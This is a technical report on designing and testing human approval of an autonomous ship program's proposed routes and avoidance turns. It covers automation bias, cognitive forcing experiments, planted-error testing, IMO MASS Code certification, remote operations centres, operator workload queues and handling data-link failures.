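For a voyage route, the gate is usually worth having. Replanning after a needless refusal takes the navigator perhaps an hour, while a route like the *Ovit*'s can put the ship on a sandbank. Even if only one route in 1,000 is bad, W could easily exceed the required 125 times R. The case for the gate is weaker for an avoidance turn in a crowded strait. A refusal there leaves the officer with less time and nearby ships on every side, so R may be almost as large as W.

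## Preventing rubber-stamping and testing for it

The IMO's MASS Code calls for watchkeeping duties that "maintain operational attentiveness", but doesn't explain how to design them. Seven remedies could help officers keep checking routes. Ships already use several of them for other purposes, but no known trial has measured whether any of them helps an officer catch a bad proposed route before approving it.

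| Remedy | Experience on ships | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The officer chooses a manoeuvre before seeing the program's | Researchers have recorded navigators' plans in a simulator | Time |
| The officer plans and the program checks | Routine for voyage plans on ECDIS | More work, and warnings that people ignore |
| The officer gives a reason or confirms a fact | No known trial | Time, and answers that become automatic |
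| The program asks less often | IMO recommends this for alerts | Some proposals go unchecked |
| A second person also approves | Masters already check officers' voyage plans | Time, and more needless refusals |
| Officers practise navigating by hand | Ordinary watchkeeping without the program | Less use of the program |
| Officers can refuse without penalty | SOLAS protects the master's decisions | Some needless refusals |

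### Choosing a manoeuvre first

An officer who chooses a manoeuvre before seeing the program's proposal can compare the two. At minute 2 of the crossing encounter, the program could report the conflict but hide its proposed 30° turn until the officer has marked a manoeuvre on the chart. If the officer marks a reduction in speed because of a fishing boat to starboard, the mismatch shows that either the officer or the program has missed something.

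Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

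| | Correct ingredient, all questions | Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice. But accuracy across all questions didn't improve, which implies that participants did about five percentage points worse when the advice was right. That matters for an approval step where nearly all proposals are good. If the same changes applied to 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad, the officer would stop about two more bad ones and refuse about 50 more good ones.

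The three versions did not differ significantly from one another. A delay is the easiest to build, and 30 seconds reduces the passing distance in the crossing encounter by only about 85 metres, but an officer who is used to the delay may do something else while waiting. Having the officer decide first at least leaves a record that they considered the traffic.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen based on officers' preferences may therefore choose the one that protects them least against the program's errors. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

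These were members of the public doing a 15-minute task with nothing at stake, so the figures don't apply to ships. In the Chalmers study, the nearest maritime example, navigators wrote down their plans before each run, but the researchers did this to measure agreement with the program. Fewer than half of the matching plans were virtually identical to the program's, which suggests that the screen should point out differences in the type of manoeuvre and ignore differences of a few degrees in heading.

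### Letting the person plan and the program check

One remedy is to have the officer enter a route and the program check it for problems. The officer cannot approve the route without thinking, because no route exists until the officer has worked one out. Planning the route also keeps the officer in practice.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* gives indirect evidence that warning of hazards, rather than recommending manoeuvres, may help prevent rubber-stamping. In its web experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased program recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the program only flagged a feature of the case, people kept to their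 own unbiased decisions. A warning such as "depth 8 metres ahead" resembles such a flag, whereas "turn 30° to starboard" is a recommendation.

ECDIS has for years been able to check a route that an officer has drawn. But officers can skip the check or leave the route unchanged despite its warnings, as the *Ovit* and *Muros* groundings show. A designer can make the check compulsory, so that track control won't follow a route with an unresolved warning. Officers will still learn to dismiss warnings if most of them are trivial.

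This suits voyage routes, where there are hours to plan. It can also work for an avoidance turn if the officer is already following the traffic, but an officer who has just arrived on the bridge may need the program's proposal as a starting point. The program's check can't detect a boat that its sensors have missed, so the officer still has to keep a lookout.

### Asking for a reason or a fact

The screen can require the officer to type a reason for approving the proposed route or to answer a question about it. Recent experiments give little support for the idea that just any kind of question will help.

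In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some answered no questions. Those who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered what-if questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that answered no questions.

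The benefit of looking for assumptions is doubtful. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that looking for assumptions was associated with less than half the odds of an accurate verdict, compared with no questions. Participants also considered the what-if questions more helpful, although they did worse with them.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested written replies in a different setting. A chatbot tried to steer 150 participants towards poor choices, such as a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Participants followed its steering 72% of the time without help and 54% of the time when a warning appeared at the right moment. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. The experiment found no benefit from requiring a reply,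 though it was too small to show that the requirement did harm. *AI Watchdog* also cites earlier research in which forcing functions failed to reduce bias in decisions made with AI.

If a gate has a box for reasons, officers will probably fill it with "OK" or "complies with Rule 15". It is better to ask for a fact that the officer has to get from outside the program and that changes each time. For example, the officer could enter the other ship's compass bearing, which is 048° at minute 4 of the crossing encounter. If the officer enters 060°, the program has the ship in the wrong place or the officer has measured a different ship, and either is a reason to stop. Taking and entering a bearing might use half a minute of the 5.3 minutes available, so the designer could reserve the question for proposals that depend on a single sensor or involve an unusual turn.

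Leaving out part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced people's reliance on incorrect suggestions in tasks that included finding the shortest path through a network. But it is hard to use that evidence to justify hiding information from an officer who has minutes to decide.

### Asking less often

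With fewer approval requests, operators can give each one more attention. IMO applies this reasoning to alerts. Under its Code, each situation should trigger no more than one alert if practicable, and the system should be able to minimize the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. Alerts should also give operators enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action.

A program can ask for approval less often by combining turns that belong to the same encounter and by waiting until it is clear that there is a conflict. It can also carry out simple, low-risk manoeuvres without approval. That makes each remaining request more likely to matter, but lets some bad proposals through without review.

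In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad, the officer stops 80% of the bad ones and accepts 90% of the good ones, so the ship carries out two bad manoeuvres. If the program now submits only 200 proposals for approval, including nine of the bad ones, the rest go ahead without review. An officer who is no more careful than before stops 7.2 of the nine and refuses about 19 good ones. About 27% of refusals are now right, up from 7%, but the ship carries out 2.8 bad manoeuvres, including the one the officer never reviewed.

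The officer has to stop 89% of the bad proposals to get back to two. We don't know whether fewer requests would raise sensitivity that far. That depends on how well the program selects the proposals that need approval. If its confidence is highest when it has missed a ship, selecting by low confidence will send the officer the wrong proposals. Known conditions such as shallow water, a turn to port or a lone radar track are therefore a safer basis for requesting approval than the program's confidence.

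### Adding a second approver

If two people each stop 80% of bad proposals independently, together they miss 4%. If either can refuse a route and each accepts 90% of the good ones, together they accept 81%. In the example, they stop 9.6 of the 10 bad proposals but refuse 188 good ones, compared with 99 for one approver.

In practice, two approvers are seldom independent. They may look at the same chart and trust the same false position, and the second may check less carefully after seeing the first's approval. If the first person catches 80% of errors and the second catches only one in five of those the first missed, together they catch 84%. On the *Ovit*, neither the master nor the chief officer checked the plan.

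To get the benefit, each approver should record a verdict before seeing the other's, and the two should check different things. For a voyage route, the navigator could check the depths leg by leg while the master considers the weather, the cargo and the crew. There is rarely time for this before an avoidance turn. The master in the crossing encounter needs eight minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, so a second approval would take longer than the review period.

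### Practising by hand and refusing freely

To keep officers' skills from fading, a company can have them plan their own manoeuvres for some encounters while the program calculates without showing its result, then compare the two afterwards. Because the company loses some of the program's benefit during this practice, it should start with open water and light traffic. Officers can then practise dangerous encounters in a simulator.

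General training about errors of judgement is less dependable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results among health workers. In one randomised trial, mental health professionals who learned about these errors made fewer mistakes in written cases. In another study, training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their diagnostic errors. Officers probably need practice reviewing bad routes more than they need a lecture on automation bias.

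Practice won't help an officer who can see that a route is bad but is afraid to reject it. The MASS Code calls for companies to consider "emotional pressure" on the people involved in operating the ship. When officers approve routes, this means accepting that most refusals made in good faith will turn out to be unnecessary. A company should ask what it can learn from a refusal, without making the officer justify it during the encounter or counting it against the officer's record.

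According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, managers at the shipowner Seaspan used data from Orca AI's watchkeeping assistant to review how captains handled arrivals and departures. They gave the captains feedback and recognised outstanding performance. Torsten Pedersen, who led the work, reports immediate safety improvements, but the article gives no figures.

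### Testing the gate in a simulator

Testing whether a remedy works on a particular ship requires giving its officers some bad proposals. The trial should use the finished screen, the planned time limit and officers similar to the eventual users. Beforehand, experts should independently judge which proposals are bad and drop the cases on which they disagree, as in the Norwegian simulator experiment.

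The bad proposals should cover different faults, such as a missing ship, a false position, the wrong rule, shallow water and a flaw in the return leg. The display won't show some of these, so the simulator must provide radar, a view from the bridge and an independent way to check the ship's position. The trial also needs good proposals, to measure how often officers reject them needlessly.

An approval gate needs a measure of what the officer does with bad information, and checking the equipment and asking the crew for their opinions cannot replace it. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes an assessment of Orca AI's camera system on a container ship sailing 828 nautical miles from Italy to Malta by way of Montenegro. The classification society Lloyd's Register measured precision (how many of the reported objects were real) and recall (how many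 of the real objects the system reported), and collected the crew's feedback. These measures show only whether the officer gets good information.

Designers should run the trial with and without any remedy they are considering. If officers who are required to take a compass bearing catch no more errors than officers who aren't, the requirement only uses up time.

### How many bad proposals a test needs

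An officer who misses 10% of bad proposals has a 4.7% chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of catching 29 in a row. So if an officer catches 29 out of 29, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 10%. A test with 28 bad proposals is too short, because the chance of catching them all is 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit.

The general rule for a test without misses is to find the smallest number n for which:

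(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Here m is the miss rate that the test has to rule out. If the test allows a few misses, it needs more bad proposals:

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The shortest test often fails good officers. An officer who misses only 2% of bad proposals has a 56% chance of catching all 29, so he or she fails almost half the time. The same officer passes 77% of the time with 46 proposals and one miss allowed, and 88% of the time with 61 proposals and two misses allowed. The designer must choose the test before seeing the results, because adding proposals after a miss until the officer passes would make the 95% confidence level meaningless.

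The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of a miss. Catching 29 versions of one shallow-water error shows only that the officer can catch that error. If seven officers share the 29 proposals, a perfect result is some evidence about the group but little evidence about its weakest member. Officers differed widely in the Norwegian experiment, so a company should test each officer or use a larger group than the table indicates.

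A tester has to plant these errors because ordinary service would produce them very slowly. If one proposal in 100 is bad, a ship would need about 2,900 proposals to get 29 bad ones, which would take two years at four proposals a day. Several officers would share the work, and nobody would be certain which proposals were bad.

A simulator trial can contain any share of bad proposals, but the share affects how officers behave. If half are bad, 58 proposals are enough, which takes about five hours at five minutes each. But officers will soon expect errors, so the result will be closer to the best they can do. If one in 10 is bad, the trial takes 290 proposals and about 24 hours, spread over several days. If one in 100 is bad, it takes about 240 hours. A practical compromise is to run a short trial with many errors to find out which faults officers can detect, then long simulated watches with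 a few errors to find out whether they keep checking the proposals.

### Planting errors safely

Airport security has long used planted errors to test screeners. Software known as threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should flag it, and the software then shows that the weapon was a test. This gives screeners practice with things they almost never see, and gives managers a record of what screeners catch. The method addresses people's known tendency in visual searches to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

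Three features of the method matter for ships. The machine reveals the test straight away, so nobody searches a bag for a weapon that isn't there. The images have to look real and change often, or screeners learn to recognise the fakes. The score covers only the kinds of threat in the image library, so it may be a poor guide to how well screeners detect new kinds.

Unlike a bag on a conveyor belt, a ship keeps moving during the test, so the program must not be able to carry out a planted turn towards a shoal if an officer approves it. Tests should therefore plant errors only in a simulator or in shadow mode, where the program works on real data but has no connection to the steering or engines.

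Even with the steering disconnected, a test can be dangerous if the officer on watch sees it. A false ship on the working display could make the officer turn the ship by hand, and a planted proposal could take attention away from real traffic. The officer might also dismiss a genuine fault as another test. It is safer for an off-watch officer to review recorded encounters at a separate terminal. This review cannot test whether the officer would have seen a boat through the window, so the company still needs a bridge simulator.

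In shadow mode, an officer can review one planted error a week, hidden among ordinary proposals, or 29 in about seven months. The officer should learn whether the decision was right immediately after each one, while the reasons for it are still fresh. But an off-watch officer knows that the decision won't affect the ship, so may be more or less careful than usual.

### Certification under the MASS Code

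If the MASS Code applies to a ship, a test of the gate can form part of her approval. Chapter 6 of IMO's Code sets out five steps, which may overlap:

1. The applicant describes the concept and drafts a first design.
2. The administration reviews that design and approves it.
3. The applicant tests the systems, partly in simulation.
4. The administration decides on final approval.
5. The ship operates under any conditions set during the process.

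In step 2, the applicant submits a verification and validation plan, which should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and its fallback states. The applicant also submits a summary of how people and systems share the tasks, which should let the administration evaluate the operators' expected workload. Both documents are good places to specify bad proposals and time limits. Remote operators should actively help validate the system in realistic scenarios before certification. This recommendation doesn't mention officers on board, but the same reasoning applies to them.

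The Code sets no maximum miss rate for approvers. It calls for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the applicant and the administration should agree on criteria for evaluating that level. An applicant could propose a miss rate below 10% for named types of error, but the figure would be a judgement, because nobody knows how often masters catch bad plans on conventional ships.

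Chapter 5 allows an administration to issue provisional certificates so that a ship can start operating during step 3. Before full-scale tests, the applicant must test the individual systems, and the administration must accept any simulation results. The certificate limits the tests to a stated period and area. The ship should also have extra safeguards, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For a gate, the program could propose turns while the officer steers every one by hand.

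Under an annex to the Code, simulation should not replace full-scale testing. An approval gate needs evidence from both, because a simulator can safely show how many bad proposals officers catch, while trials at sea can show how long reviews take, how often officers refuse good proposals, and whether the sensors work in rain and darkness.

A ship's approval doesn't last if the ship changes. When a change alters the description of how the ship operates, the applicant should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and major software modifications call for an additional survey. The company should also retest the step where officers approve routes after a large update, even if the screen looks the same, because the new version may make errors that officers have never seen.

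### What to log and watch in service

Paragraph 9.10 of the Code says what records a ship should keep:

- Systems should log data for analysing performance, failures and incidents.
- The ship should store the data electronically for a set period of at least 30 days.
- The log should have enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions and any remote operation.
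- For data stored on board, there should be a means to protect them during an incident and retrieve them afterwards.
- The administration and marine investigators should get the data on request.

The SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, a ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, should also apply to every ship under the Code.

Thirty days of records may be enough to investigate an accident but not to judge an approver. At four proposals a day, they cover 120 proposals, of which perhaps one is bad. A company should keep a smaller record of each decision for years: the proposal exactly as it appeared, the data and software version behind it, the time of each action, the approver's answer, and what the ship did next.

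Four measures can warn of rubber-stamping, but each has an innocent explanation as well:

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Reviews take a few seconds even in heavy traffic | The officer had already worked out the turn |
| Share refused | Refusals become rare or stop | The program has improved |
| Relevant data opened | The officer never opens the chart or sensor details | The officer used the radar or looked outside |
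| Outcome after refusal | The officer turns late or passes too close | The encounter was unusually difficult |

Patterns over time reveal rubber-stamping better than single decisions do. An attentive officer should usually take longer over a difficult proposal than an easy one, so identical review times for both are more suspicious than short ones. None of these measures should become a target. If the company requires officers to open the chart before every approval, the log will record that they opened it, but not whether they looked at it.

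A high approval rate alone does not show whether officers are checking proposals properly. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad, and each approves 98%. The first refuses all 10 bad proposals and 10 good ones, while the second refuses 20 good proposals and approves every bad one. Similarly, a rate of 100% could mean that the program made no errors or that nobody was checking.

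To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine the proposals. After a refusal, the company can simulate the rejected route and compare it with what the officer did. This shows whether the refusal was right, and whether the officer's manoeuvre left the ship in a better or worse position. The comparison is approximate, because other ships might have acted differently if the ship had taken the proposed route.

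Reviewers should also examine approvals, because they include the errors the officer missed. In the earlier example, the officer approves 893 proposals, including two bad ones. A random sample of 100 approvals has only a 21% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers should therefore add to the sample the approvals most likely to be wrong, such as those that took only a few seconds, relied on one sensor, or led to a much smaller passing distance than the program predicted.

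The company should decide in advance what will prompt action. If an officer's reviews become much shorter over three months, for example, the next step could be a simulator session with planted errors. If the officer still catches them, the shorter reviews may just reflect experience. If the officer misses them, the company should examine the screen, the workload and the number of approval requests before blaming the officer, especially if other officers miss the same errors.

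## Approving routes from a remote operations centre

So far, the officer reviewing the 30° turn has been on the bridge. A shipowner can also put that person in a remote operations centre, which may be hundreds of miles away and serve several ships. The approver ashore must make the same decision in the same 5.3 minutes, but sees the encounter only through the ship's sensors and a data link. The approver may also be busy with another ship when the proposal appears.

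### What the approver can check from ashore

Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators depend more on technology because they lack the physical cues they would have aboard. An officer on the bridge can feel the ship start to roll, hear the engine change and step outside for a better look.

An approver ashore who sees only the program's list of detected ships can't notice a fishing boat missing from it. Live cameras and the unprocessed radar picture are more useful, since the approver may spot a boat that the program didn't classify as one. The radar picture doesn't help if the radar has failed.

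An approver ashore can still make some checks, such as measuring the radar range to a charted headland. The centre may also have sources of information that the ship lacks, such as coastal radar, data from the company's other ships, or a telephone line to the local traffic service. A designer who moves the approver ashore should put at least one such source on the screen to replace the view from the window.

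Local knowledge is harder to replace. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* gives the example of Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast where the sailing directions warn of steep, breaking seas, especially when the tide is going out. A turn towards that water could pass the program's depth check and still put a small ship among breakers. An officer who regularly sails there would know of the danger, but an operator with ships on three coasts might not.

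Under IMO's MASS Code, the ship and the centre should rank their data so that the most important gets through when the link's capacity falls. If approval messages rank high and camera pictures rank low, the operator can still approve a route after losing the camera view. The screen should therefore show how old each picture is, and the system should block approval of any turn that depends on a view the operator has lost.

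In the crossing encounter, the ships are closing at about 21 knots, so a picture that froze 30 seconds ago shows the other ship about 330 metres too far away. A delay of a second or two hardly matters when the turn is minutes away, but it matters a great deal when steering a ship into harbour by remote control.

### Steering, supervising or waiting for a call

Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator controls the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors it and intervenes only when needed. An approval gate is closer to supervision, but the operator must decide on every turn.

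A supervisor can work as a backup operator, who follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, or as a passive-control operator, who stays on standby until the system sends a request for help.

In the crossing encounter, a backup operator has been following the other ship since the radar detected it and can spend nearly all of the 5.3 minutes checking the turn. An operator on standby first has to find out which ship is calling, where it is and what else is nearby. If that takes two minutes, 3.3 minutes remain, slightly less than the 3.5 that a careful review might need. An operator on standby also can't catch a danger that the program has missed, because the program won't call about it.

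Continuous watching is expensive, and it is only a partial solution because people's attention drifts when automation works well. An operator who waits for calls can cover more ships, which will appeal to owners. A reasonable compromise is to watch continuously in busy or shallow water and wait for calls in open ocean, where the program can give more warning.

In their review, Zhang and colleagues map operators' tasks and find that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. At those moments, the operator often has to join a situation already under way.

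### An experiment on taking over

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested how well 32 navigators and video gamers took control from automation in simulated scenarios. Each participant first dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them. They then dealt with a takeover, in which they had to detect the event themselves and take control without being asked.

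| What the researchers varied | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Navigators or gamers | Both had useful skills, and neither group excelled over the other |
| Monitoring time beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Number of ships | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with 3 |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
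| Decision support system | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |

The result on the number of ships is the most relevant to an approval gate, because it suggests that supervising three ships impairs performance even before several of them need attention at once. But the participants had to take control within a minute at most, while an approver has several minutes and has to judge somebody else's plan. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but can't establish how many ships one person can safely supervise.

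The result on monitoring time is only partly reassuring, because thirty minutes is a small part of a four-hour watch. The participants also knew that they were in an experiment and had reason to expect something to happen, unlike an operator who has had no calls for three weeks.

The study also doesn't show that gamers could replace navigators. It had 32 participants and 32 combinations of conditions (five factors with two settings each), so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups or one that appeared only under pressure. Taking control quickly also requires different knowledge from judging whether a turn complies with the COLREGs. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should in any case have qualifications at least as high as those required by IMO's training convention, plus training in remote operations.

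### Getting an operator into the loop quickly

Porathe proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", a window that opens by itself when the ship's program needs help. It would have three parts:

- a summary of the situation, with the information needed for a decision one to ten minutes ahead and nothing else;
- the program's view of the situation and what it intends to do;
- simple controls for choosing a different action.

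A timer would count down to when the program acts by itself, and the screen would state what it will do. For a crossing encounter, Porathe sketches the program's chosen turn as a solid green line, with a number showing its certainty. Dashed green lines show other manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines show ones that don't. The operator can click on any of these lines or steer with the joystick.

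In Porathe's design, the program may already be carrying out its preferred manoeuvre while the operator is reading. Porathe argues that a ship's program should always have its own plan and never simply hand the problem to the operator. He wants to avoid a repeat of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the automation handed control to pilots who couldn't make sense of their instruments.

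This display is therefore built for a program that acts unless somebody overrules it. To use it at an approval gate, the designer would have to make the program wait for a click. When the countdown ended, the program would apply the default for an unanswered proposal. The summary and the list of alternatives would work equally well in either design.

Porathe acknowledges that the display opens only if the program has recognised a problem, and that the operator loses time reading the wrong information if the diagnosis is wrong. The operator should therefore be able to reach the radar and cameras without going through the program's selection. Porathe developed the idea during the pandemic without interviewing or testing users, so there is no measurement of how many seconds it would save.

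### How many ships one operator can cover

Owners have a strong reason to give each operator more ships. Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF says in Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that ships need to become more independent so that one crew can oversee several. According to Porathe, the MUNIN project assumed that an operator would monitor up to six ships in relaxed conditions.

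A simple queue shows how quickly approvals can pile up. Suppose each ship makes three proposals an hour and a review takes four minutes on average. The model assumes that:

- proposals arrive at random, independently of one another;
- review times vary widely around the average (an exponential distribution);
- one operator reviews them in order of arrival and has no other work;
- every proposal waits until the operator answers it.

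Let λ be the number of proposals an hour from all the ships together, and μ the number that the operator could review in an hour, here 15. The mean wait before a review begins is:

Mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

For three ships, λ is 9, so the mean wait is 9 / (15 × 6) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes. The table also gives the waits if every review takes exactly four minutes. In that case, the operator has to start within 1.3 minutes to finish within the 5.3 minutes of the crossing encounter. The last column shows how often the operator would start later than that.

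| Ships | Share of time spent reviewing | Mean wait, varied reviews (minutes) | Mean wait, equal reviews (minutes) | Reviews that start too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 32% |
| 3 | 60% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 51% |
| 4 | 80% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 74% |

With three ships, the mean wait is longer than the whole review time in the crossing encounter, although the operator is idle 40% of the time. A manager who looked only at workload might conclude that the operator could handle another ship. With five ships, proposals arrive as fast as the operator can review them, and the queue keeps growing.

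The wait depends heavily on how long each review takes. If moving from one ship to another adds a minute to each review, the mean wait for three ships rises from 6 minutes to 15. A display that helps the operator understand a new situation quickly could therefore shorten the wait by much more than the time it saves on each review.

These rates are invented and describe fairly busy water. If each ship makes only four proposals a day, a proposal to an operator with six ships waits about 17 seconds on average. Six ships may therefore be reasonable in open ocean and far too many near a port. The company should set the number of ships per operator by where the ships are and what they are doing, and change it during the voyage.

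The model is too pessimistic about the queue in one respect, because real proposals expire instead of waiting forever. Each one that expires shortens the queue, but leaves a ship to follow her default without an answer. In other respects the model is too optimistic. Ships on the same route may meet the same traffic or fog together, so their proposals will arrive in bunches. A hurried operator may also approve routes without checking them, which would reduce waiting times but defeat the purpose of human approval.

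Sorting proposals by deadline instead of arrival would help, since a turn due in three minutes shouldn't wait behind one due in ten. Sharing ships between operators would help more. If two operators each have three ships, the mean wait is 6 minutes. If they share all six and whoever is free takes the next proposal, the mean wait falls to 2.25 minutes. However, both operators then have to know six ships, and some of that gain disappears if unfamiliarity makes reviews longer.

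### What the MASS Code says about several ships

The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but under paragraph 5.9.4, a centre that operates several ships should have a minimum safe manning document for each of them. This document states how many people a ship needs and with what qualifications. The centre should also have a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, and every flag administration that issued one of the documents should approve the plan.

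The plan matters because separate documents could hide a shortage. If the documents for three ships each require one navigator, the plan has to show whether three people fill those roles or one person covers all three. If the ships fly different flags, each flag's administration has to accept this arrangement.

Paragraph 6.4.2 gives the example of a centre whose operators the administration approved to control one ship. Before a second ship joins, it may be necessary to review the assumptions behind that approval. On the figures above, the second ship raises the mean wait from 1 minute to 2.7 minutes, so the company should repeat its simulator trial with two ships and include proposals that arrive at the same time.

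Paragraph 13.4 covers alerts. A workstation that presents alerts for several ships should be able to sort them by ship and pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. If one of those operators was responsible for three ships, the other two are left without an approver, so the plan has to name who takes them.

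Under the Code, each ship should have only one master at a time, but the Code doesn't limit how many ships one master may have. Passing alerts to a colleague won't help if the colleague's queue is also full. Da Luz wants IMO's trial period to test competing alerts from several ships, poor connections, and transfers of command between centres.

### Passing approval authority between ship and shore

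A ship may have an officer aboard near the coast and an approver ashore in open sea, or the company may move her from one centre to another when the shift changes. Paragraph 14.2.1 of the Code sets out the rules for command:

- The master may be on the ship or in a remote operations centre.
- If there are crew or other people aboard, the master should be aboard too.
- Several masters may be responsible in turn during a voyage, but only one at any moment.
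- A new master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility.

The Code treats control of the ship's systems separately. Control should be possible from only one place at a time, and transferring it should not interrupt it. Both the ship and the centre should clearly show where control is. An officer aboard and an operator ashore may share a watch if the lines of authority are clear.

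Approval authority needs the same care, because two people with an "approve" button may each assume that the other is checking. A designer could build the transfer in four steps:

1. The person giving up authority sends the new approver the voyage plan, the open proposals, any approvals still in force and any agreements made by radio.
2. The new approver looks at the traffic and reports being ready.
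3. The ship records the change and confirms it to both.
4. The old approver's button stops working.

The ship should keep the record of who has authority, since it is the only place that both people's messages have to reach. If the link fails before step 3, the old approver keeps authority. If that person can no longer reach the ship either, the ship follows its lost-link procedure.

Handing over a ship in the middle of an encounter is risky. If an operator ashore receives the 30° proposal at minute 2 and hands the ship to an officer aboard at minute 4, the officer has 3.3 minutes left to learn what the operator already knew and review the turn. It is better to finish the manoeuvre first, as officers already do when changing watches. If an emergency forces a handover, an approved turn that has begun should normally continue, but the new approver should review any approved turn that the ship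 hasn't yet begun.

### When the link fails after approval

If an operator ashore approves the 30° turn at minute 4, for execution at minute 5, and the link then fails, the outcome depends on whether the approval reached the ship.

| What got through | What the ship does | What the operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Treats the proposal as unanswered and goes to her default | Only that they pressed "approve" |
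| The approval, but not the ship's confirmation | Turns at minute 5 | Only that they pressed "approve" |
| The approval and the confirmation | Turns at minute 5 | That the ship intended to turn |

An operator can't tell the top two cases apart. The screen should therefore show "sent", "received" and "turning" as separate stages, instead of going green when the operator presses the button.

The network may also delay a message. If the approval arrives at minute 15 and the ship then turns, the CPA is about 0.6 miles instead of 1.5. The approval must include its expiry time and conditions so that the ship can check them without the link and discard an approval that is out of date. This requires the clocks aboard and ashore to agree.

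If a rejection sent from shore is lost, the ship makes the rejected turn under a veto window, but under a gate nothing changes at first because the program is still waiting for approval. An owner who uses a veto window from ashore could reduce this risk by having the program treat silence as consent only while it can confirm that the link is working.

A ship with nobody aboard can't wait indefinitely for approval. If the link stays down and another ship is approaching, the program has to act without approval or let the ships pass too close. As Porathe notes, the program on the ship must then make the decision. The owner may have required approval because the program wasn't reliable enough to turn the ship unsupervised, but it has to do so when the link fails. Its emergency manoeuvres therefore need testing to the same standard as those of a ship that never requires human approval.

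Under the MASS Code, a single failure shouldn't reduce the capacity of the connection, and a ship that loses the connection should enter a fallback state when necessary. Porathe recalls that MUNIN's ship was to stop if it lost contact, and argues that stopping isn't always best. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 miles, the ship could carry on for a while and wait for the connection to return. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then hover or anchor while broadcasting a recorded warning by radio.

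A brief interruption needn't trigger any of this. In the crossing encounter, a ship that loses the link at minute 3 can wait until minute 7.3, because her operator's answer would still be useful until then. The waiting time should depend on the traffic, because a fixed limit of, say, 60 seconds would be too short here and too long in a harbour.

For short interruptions in the link to the ship, Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's program ashore, which he calls a digital twin. Both copies receive the same information, so they should reach the same decisions. When the link drops, the copy ashore continues from the last data it received and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. It might also receive AIS reports about nearby traffic through other ships and coastal radio.

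The operator then has a moving picture instead of a blank screen and is better prepared when the link returns. But the picture soon goes out of date. If own ship turns at minute 5 and the other ship turns 10° to port just after the link fails, the copy will still predict a CPA of about 1.5 miles when the true figure is 0.9. The copy can also be wrong about whether the approval reached the ship. If it assumes the approval arrived when it didn't, the screen ashore shows the ship turning while she is still heading north. The display should mark everything after the interruption as simulated and show both possible tracks until the ship confirms which one she took.

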